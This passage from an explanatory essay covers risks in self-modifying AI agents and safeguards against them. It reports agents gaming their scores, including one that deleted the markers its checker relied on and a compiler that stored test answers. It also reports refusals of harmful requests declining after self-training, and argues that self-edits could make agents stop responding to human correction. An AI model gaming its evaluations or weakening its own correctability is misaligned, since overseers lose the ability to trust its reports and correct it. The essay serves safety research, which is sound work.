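Changes to the weights had a similar effect. Some models invented their own coding problems and trained on their attempts to solve them. All of these models became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues tested two of them every 10 training steps and found that safety declined gradually. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. An agent for using computers that had avoided phishing websites stopped avoiding them after it trained itself.

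The decline can also be sudden. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed.

Shao and colleagues had agents build a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where a security flaw would matter. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. This shows that the agents build and use tools carelessly, but without an earlier version to compare them with, it doesn't show that self-modification made them more careless.

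These rates come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better or worse. But the cause doesn't depend on the model. A loop that scores only programming won't reject an edit for making the agent less likely to refuse a harmful request.

An attacker can also manipulate the score. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that a tampered benchmark can leave flaws in a self-modifying agent that often persist after further rounds on clean benchmarks.

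### Edits that make an agent harder to correct

People could try to repair an agent that has become less safe by training it on corrections. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent's own edits could make such corrections stop working, even if the agent has no motive to resist them. In Everitt and colleagues' model, by contrast, a realistic agent resists correction to protect its goals.

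Their simplest example is a learner that responds to two signals, the reward for its tasks and corrections from people. Corrections sometimes lower the task reward, so an edit that makes the learner less sensitive to them can raise its score. If each such edit halves the weight the learner gives to corrections, ten edits reduce that weight to 1/1,024 of its original value. If the effect of a correction is proportional to its weight, a lesson that once took 10 corrections now takes about 10,000. The learner may still do its tasks well and pass every test of its current behaviour.

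Wang and colleagues describe other routes to the same result:

- The agent drops internal distinctions that don't help with its tasks, such as the one between honest and deceptive answers. It then can't represent what a correction about deception is about.
- The agent changes how it decides which edits to accept, and begins to reject the ones that would correct it.
- The agent's capacity grows so much that it can memorise a few corrections as exceptions without changing how it behaves in general. This follows from their earlier theorem on capacity and learning.

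An agent is called "teachable" if it can still learn from new human information after any series of self-modifications that its safeguards allow. This requires more than a training procedure that still runs, because the procedure can keep running after corrections have stopped having much effect.

The argument is mostly theoretical so far. Wang and colleagues support it with a small artificial example in which visible competence stays nearly the same while corrections lose their effect. They don't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems. They also cite research on loss of plasticity, which found that neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn from new experience. This loss happens without self-modification, so it makes the danger more plausible but doesn't show that agents would cause it by selecting their own edits.

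The danger also depends on what the agent can change. If an agent edits only its scaffold, the underlying language model is unchanged, and developers can restore an earlier version of the agent from the archive. The argument is stronger for systems that change their own weights or learning rules, especially if nobody keeps the old copies.

### Were these cases harmless?

One reply, supported by some evidence, is that the known cases are small and that people caught them. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in an isolated environment with strict time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents it produced. They found the missing markers by reading the record of changes. Hidden tests immediately exposed the compiler that had only stored its answers.

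But you can't tell from a list of caught cases how many others people missed. The researchers who found the edit to the markers were already studying invented tool use, had designed the markers themselves, and had good reason to look more closely when they saw a perfect score after two modifications. Sakana AI accepts that keeping a record makes cheating easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. The record is also less useful for detecting the kind of decline Shao and colleagues found. A reviewer who read the improved workflow would have seen a sensible way to choose between three answers, and only a separate test revealed the drop in refusals.

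### Aiming the loop at safety

Another reply is that the same loop could make agents safer if the score included safety. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-improving agent could develop better internal safeguards or make itself easier to understand. Version 96 is modest evidence for this, since it reduced invented tool use without cheating. But the evidence comes from one run with three tasks, and the same run produced version 114, which did cheat. An agent can hack a safety score in the same way as a coding score.

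Srikanth and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% without anyone selecting for it. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a type of neural network, and counted a combination as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster by itself but either kept less than half of that speed-up during training or crashed. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

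Two features of the system may explain the decline. First, it selected agents by a hidden grade. About a quarter of the rewrites it rejected had beaten the current agent on the visible scores, some perhaps by luck, and a rule based on those scores could have accepted them all. Second, the final agent had added a reminder to its prompts that hidden data would decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise.

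Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the improvement. They also didn't report a comparison run that selected agents by their visible scores, so the improvement may or may not be due to the hidden grade.

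## Which parts should the agent be unable to change?

Zhang and colleagues could trace the missing markers to a single edit because the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its archive outside the code that agents may rewrite. If agents could have rewritten the archive, a careless edit might have erased the evidence. But protecting a part from changes also prevents the agent from improving it, even if people designed it badly.

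| Fixed part | What people can rely on | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | A score of 60 means the same for version 1 and version 100 | Add harder tasks once it solves the present ones |
| Selection rule | A version can't favour its own descendants | Spend the testing budget more wisely |
| Permissions | An edit can't reach other people's files | Look something up on a website that the designers didn't allow |
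| Record of changes | Engineers can find and undo any edit | Store the record in a more useful form |
| Stop mechanism | An operator can end a run at any time | Finish an important job first |

### How much should be editable?

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues argue for letting the agent change more, since any fixed part limits how far the rest can improve. Their runs stopped improving within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and the scoring never changed. They would like future systems to modify their search procedure, their evaluation, the environment they run in and eventually their hardware.

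Except in one preliminary trial, they kept all of these fixed, along with the language model, the task data and the number of iterations. They did this for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable.

In that trial, the newest hyperagent could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially picked them at random. The table shows combined test scores for paper review and robot reward design over five runs. The starting agent scored 0.030.

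| Rule for choosing parents | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then rewritten by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Designed by hand | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of a well-known method that adds a bonus to each candidate's score:

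bonus = w × √(ln(all children + 1) / (this version's children + 1))

With 50 children in the archive and w set to 0.1, a version with no children gets a bonus of 0.20 and one with nine children gets 0.06, so neglected versions have a chance of being chosen. The agents later added terms for diversity and recency, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rules became too complicated and sensitive. The trial gives no sign that keeping this rule fixed holds the agents back, though five runs could easily miss a moderate effect.

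A fixed selection rule also leaves an agent some control over selection. Zhang and colleagues point out that a hyperagent could run an evolutionary search inside one round of self-modification. It could choose among the resulting drafts by any criterion, and the fixed rule would apply only to the draft it submitted.

### The case for a fixed core

Letting the agent change its evaluator is riskier than letting it change its selection rule. A bad selection rule wastes test runs, but the scores on held-out tasks will show that progress has slowed. A bad evaluator produces misleading scores, which can hide the problem. Suppose an agent proposes a new benchmark. If it scores this change with the new benchmark, a benchmark that gives every version full marks will win. If it uses the old benchmark, the score stays the same, because the agent solves the same tasks as before. A Gödel machine could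 in principle judge the change by its effect on all later reward, but an agent that relies on test scores can't.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues consider giving an agent written principles of conduct from the start. Getting the agent to keep them is difficult, because an edit that deletes a principle may not lower its score on a coding benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it, but they haven't tested this.

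Weaver uses logic to reach a similar design, in which the new version can reason but not act. A coding agent built this way could freely change its prompts, memory and search tools, while a fixed program controlled which commands ran. The two-gate rule also needs a fixed part, because a limit on capacity is useless if the agent can raise it.

People can still change the core that the agent can't. They can replace the benchmark between runs, and Zhang and colleagues recommend refreshing evaluations regularly to make them harder to game. The evaluator then improves only as fast as people improve it, which seems a reasonable limit while the agents still depend on people to notice when a score no longer measures what it should.

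### What each safeguard catches and misses

Isolation is the most common safeguard. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents both ran in containers, closed-off environments inside a computer, with limits on running time and other resources. A container stops a faulty edit from damaging other programs, and a time limit ends a loop that would otherwise run forever. Neither improves the agent itself. If an edit makes the agent less likely to refuse harmful requests, the flaw may not show in the container, and it remains when someone takes the agent out and gives it real work.

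A traceable lineage lets people find the edit that caused a problem and go back to the version before it. The agent must not be able to write to this record. Hyperagents also keep their own useful notes and score histories, but a later edit can change or delete those, much as EURISKO's heuristics could edit the record of who had discovered what. Rollback also can't undo what the agent has already done outside the container, and it helps only after someone notices a problem.

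Hiding the evaluation makes it harder for an agent to tailor an edit to the test. The hyperagents never had access to their final test tasks, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't stop agents from gaming the practice scores that guide the search. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers even though the checker's code was hidden, because the agent could edit the code that produced them. An evaluator is therefore only as secure as its evidence, so it should, for example, record tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's log.

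Designers can also make safety a condition for accepting an edit, to guard against losses like the 45-point fall in refusals of harmful requests that Shao and colleagues measured. The condition should be a separate minimum, because in a combined score other gains can outweigh a loss of safety. If the total is 90% coding and 10% refusals, the fall in refusals lowers it by 4.5 points, while a gain of 6 points in coding raises it by 5.4, so the rule accepts the edit. A separate minimum, such as a refusal rate of at least 98%, would reject it. The minimum should also be the same for every version. If each version may refuse 1 point less than its parent, 45 edits can produce the same fall. Even a well-designed condition covers only the behaviour that someone thought to measure, and an agent can game a safety test like any other.

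All of these safeguards fail if an edit can change the core. Proof is more practical for the core than for the whole agent, because the core can be small and changes rarely. Engineers could prove once that no version of the agent, whatever its code, can write to the evaluator's files. Proofs about the seL4 kernel already establish something similar for ordinary applications. The proof's assumptions may still be wrong, and it doesn't cover influence through permitted channels. For example, if a language model grades the agent's answers, the agent can raise its grade by writing something persuasive, without changing any protected files.

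A person who approves each new version can notice problems that no test covers. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no such step, and Zhang and colleagues leave open what role people should have as these systems grow more complex. But a reviewer can also miss a harmful edit because it looks harmless, as the edit that removed the markers did.

### The file-search tool, step by step

Suppose a coding agent has a fixed core, a small program that starts each new version in a container, tests it, records its edits and can stop the whole process. The agent may edit everything else, including its file-search tool and its instructions for writing edits.

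The agent writes a search tool that builds an index. Its first draft tries to index every file on the computer, and the core ends the run after ten minutes. The second draft indexes only the current project. The core saves the edit in its record, then runs the old and new versions of the agent on 200 bug reports that the agent has never seen. The core checks the repairs with its own copies of the projects' tests, so the agent gains nothing by deleting tests that its code fails.

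The new version does better on 14 tasks and worse on 4, which is enough to pass a single test at the 5% significance level. If the core's designers set a separate minimum score for tasks in which the agent has to find text it has just written, the edit fails because the index goes out of date. Otherwise, the core misses the flaw. The core also sends the new version a set of harmful requests, and the new version refuses as many as the old one did.

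Suppose the designers did think of it. The agent's third draft of the tool updates the index after each edit the agent makes, and it passes every test. A reviewer reading the code asks what happens when a human colleague edits a file, a case the tests missed because the agent always worked alone in them. The agent adds a check of when each file last changed, and the reviewer approves the tool. A reviewer in a hurry might have missed the problem until a customer complained a month later. Engineers could then restore the old tool in minutes, but they would still have to look for bad repairs the agent had made in the meantime.

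The fixed core has a drawback here too. On a very large project, building the index takes 20 minutes and would save hours over a week's work, but the core stops every run after ten minutes. The agent can report the problem, but only a person can raise the limit.

### When versions arrive faster than people can review them

Human reviewers could have kept up with the experiments so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine made roughly six versions a day on SWE-bench. A reviewer who had to approve only the version put into use could have read just the six edits that led to the best one.

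Faster systems would be harder for people to review. If an agent produced 500 acceptable edits a day and each took half an hour to review, each day's edits would take 250 hours, or a full day's work for about 31 people. Reviewers could read a random tenth of the edits, but they would miss about 90% of the bad ones, even if they recognised every bad edit they read. Later versions also build on earlier ones. If reviewers found a bad edit after a week, there might be 3,500 newer edits on top of it, and going back to the version before it would discard them all.

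AI companies already face a milder version of this problem. According to Scientific American, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. Anthropic reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer, so reading all of it as carefully as before would take eight times as long.

One option is to have a model do the reviewing. Zhang and colleagues mention training models to judge as people would, but note that it is uncertain how well this would scale or keep up with changing human values. Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they had models review their own work for reward hacking, so a designer can't yet count on model reviewers. A simpler option is for the core to stop producing new versions whenever, say, 20 are waiting for approval. The agent would then improve only as fast as people could review it, which removes much of the reason for automating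 the work. But without some such limit, people are likely to end up approving edits that nobody has read.

### Proposed rules for developers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar wait for whole companies on November 30, 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a much more capable new model could not help develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The plan would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let regulators block training or internal use. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its successor without human participation, and he wants to prevent this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic is adopting a wait of only 14 days. The company has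 also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and says this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues.

Critics disagree about whether the plan is too weak or too strict. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that progress could still accelerate dramatically under these waits. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval might only make risky development look safe. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and makers of small custom models can't. Amodei's outline would exempt smaller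 companies, which partly answers Sacks's objection. Westover and Sheffield's objection is harder to answer, because a wait gives evaluators more time but no better idea of what to look for.
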